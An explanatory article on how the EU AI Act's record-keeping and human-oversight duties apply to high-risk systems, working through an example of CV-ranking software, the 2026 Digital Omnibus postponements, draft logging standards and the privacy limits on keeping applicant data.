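Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers for the logs under their control. An employer that runs recruitment software itself will hold the log, but if the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will probably hold most of it.

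Keeping logs for only six months may not be enough. If rejected candidates can bring discrimination claims after eight months, a company that deletes its logs after six would have trouble arguing that the period was appropriate, though the Act doesn't settle the point. The Commission's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain data it needs to assess compliance, but an order can't recover logs already deleted.

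### Human oversight is a separate duty

Article 14 requires providers to design each high-risk system so that people can oversee it during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

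A log can help the people overseeing an AI system notice a problem, but intervening is up to them. An employer could keep a perfect record of how the system ranked job applicants without anyone ever questioning the rankings, and a recruiter could correct a ranking without the log showing why.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally forbids a deployer to act on an identification until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who checked the result. Article 14 doesn't require approval before every action by other high-risk systems.

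### The amended dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun for Annex III systems. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the following dates:

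| Systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

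The exemption in the third row could delay the law's effect for years. The Parliament and Council explain that it covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies already sold. A vendor that first sold a ranking product in November 2027 could still sell it to new employers in 2029 without meeting Article 12, as long as the design stayed the same. Vendors and regulators may disagree about whether a newly trained model counts as a significant change.

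Annex I also has two sections. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, which include cars and unmanned aircraft. Lawmakers are expected to add similar requirements to the rules for each sector, so the collision-avoidance networks, for example, would fall under aviation law. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements, including those on logs, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission can limit duties such as logging where another product law gives at least equal protection.

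### A system that ranks job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for an accounting job. The employer's software extracts facts from each CV, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 40 applications. Marta scores 41 and comes 312th.

The software is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do minor tasks, but this software can't qualify because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

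An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, recommends logging each run of a model with information about its context. It also recommends tracking training runs and versions of the data, so that engineers can trace a fault back to its source. Applied to the ranking software, a compliant log would probably contain most of the following:

| Entry | Purpose under Article 12 |
|---|---|
| Time, vacancy and user for each ranking | The employer's monitoring |
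| An identifier for each application, and the facts extracted from it | Finding risks, such as CVs that the software misreads |
| Each applicant's score and rank | Finding risks, and the provider's monitoring |
| Model version and the employer's settings | Recognising a substantial modification |
| Errors and missing data | Finding risks, and the provider's monitoring |
| Which applications the recruiter opened, and any changes to the ranking | The employer's monitoring |

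The last row is the least certain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. The argument is persuasive as design advice. For example, if the recruiter never opened any application below 40th place, the software in effect rejected Marta. The argument is less secure as a reading of the law, since Article 12 expressly requires the names of human reviewers only for remote biometric systems.

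An investigator might find the answer in the log. For example, the software might have read Marta's eight years at one company as a single year because of how she laid out the dates. But if the extracted facts are correct, the log contains only the number 41. A learned component produced that number, and neither the model's version nor its parameters would give a reason that a person could assess.

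The investigator could change one detail and run the software again. If Marta's score rose to 63 without her two-year career break, the break had lowered it. This test needs a working copy of the same model with the same settings, and Article 12 doesn't require anyone to keep one. The test also wouldn't show whether the model was right to give the break so much weight.

Marta's own entry also can't show whether the software treats women worse than men. Suppose half the applicants were women, but only 10 of the top 40 were. Then 5% of the women and 15% of the men reached the recruiter. To calculate these rates, the investigator needs every applicant's rank and sex, and the log may not include sex. The difference would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove that Marta would have ranked higher as a man.

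Article 12 gives Marta no right to see the log, but Article 86 may entitle her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the employer's decision. An equality body may be able to learn more, because the Omnibus lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, for information they need. The authority must obtain it from the provider or the employer if necessary.

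### Does a declaration of intent satisfy Article 12?

Sato proposes that an agent declare its goal and reasons before every action. In version 04 of the draft, Sato calls this declaration "the technical specification that satisfies" Article 12. In another passage, Sato makes the weaker claim that declarations provide the record the Article "contemplates", and adds that the draft isn't legal advice.

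Sato misstates the logging duty in Article 12. Sato describes it as requiring logs sufficient for people to review a system's decisions, but the Article contains no such general test. Sato also says that logs for all high-risk systems must record at least the time period, the objects processed and the data used. This resembles the list for remote biometric identification, which doesn't apply to other systems.

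The table separates what Article 12 states from what someone could reasonably argue.

| Feature | In the words of Article 12 | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intentions | Not mentioned. "Intended purpose" means the use that the provider intends for the system. | An agent that chooses its own actions may need a record of its reasons to be traceable enough. |
| Tamper evidence | Not mentioned | A log that staff could secretly rewrite would be a poor basis for monitoring. |
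| A check before action | Not mentioned | Article 14 may call for one where people couldn't otherwise intervene in time. |

The Article's wording therefore doesn't require declarations, and declarations alone wouldn't satisfy it. The ranking software could declare, with a confidence of 0.9, that it was ranking accountants by applying a rule, but the provider would still need the extracted facts, the scores and the model version to find a misread CV or notice that a new model had changed the results. A log that combined declarations with these entries could comply, but mainly because of the other entries.

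Sato's argument is stronger for an agent with more freedom. If a recruitment agent could email rejections on its own initiative, the employer would want to know whether it had treated a recruiter's remark as an instruction. A declaration could reveal that, though the agent's account might be wrong. The EU did not add a requirement for such declarations when it amended the Act in 2026, although agents of this kind were already in use. This is only weak evidence against Sato's reading, because the amendments were meant to simplify compliance. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, which may settle some of these questions.

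### The logging standards

Standards could specify much of what Article 12 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

The international standard for AI system logging is ISO/IEC 24970. National bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June. ISO's catalogue page for *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as under publication, in final production steps that can take up to seven weeks. European adoption may take longer. The catalogue entry for the draft European version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025),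 gave a publication date of June 2027.

ISO says the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It is designed for use with a risk management system, so a company would decide what to log partly by asking what could go wrong. One such risk for the ranking software is a CV layout it can't read.

A separate European draft, EN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the Act. VDE, a German technical association, reports that the draft is intended to become a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft sent out for comment, refers to ISO/IEC 24970. It has separate clauses on the events to record for each purpose in Article 12 and on remote biometric systems. It also covers log storage, retention, privacy and protection, and requires providers to keep reassessing which events to record.

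The clause on protecting the log may give providers a reason to adopt tamper-evident methods, though Article 12 doesn't mention them. None of the draft's headings refers to an AI system's intentions or reasons. The draft could still change, and companies can't yet rely on it for a presumption of compliance.

### Privacy and storage

Storage cost is a weak argument against keeping fuller records of text. If an employer receives 100,000 applications a year and logs 5 kilobytes for each, the year's log takes up half a gigabyte. Adding a 500-kilobyte copy of every CV brings the total to about 50 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store.

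A camera recording at 4 megabits a second produces about 43 gigabytes of video a day, or nearly 8 terabytes in six months. Article 12 requires biometric systems to log only the input that led to a match, so operators do not have to store most of this video or keep a record of everyone who walked past.

Privacy is the stronger objection to keeping CVs. The Omnibus confirms that EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the Act. That law requires companies to collect only the data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. A large archive of CVs would also attract thieves, and a record of every application a recruiter opened would let the employer monitor the recruiter as well as the software.

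The extracted facts, the score and the model version are probably worth keeping until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed, because without them nobody could investigate Marta's complaint properly. The employer could log a digest of the CV instead of the CV itself and delete the file on the usual schedule. Marta probably still has the CV she sent, and if its digest matches, the investigator can confirm that it is the one the software ranked. If the employer uses a hash chain, storing only digests in it also allows a CV to be deleted without breaking the chain.

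Checking for discrimination may require more sensitive data. An employer comparing results by ethnicity has to know the applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as a special category of data. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't do. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later investigator may therefore be unable to repeat the comparison.
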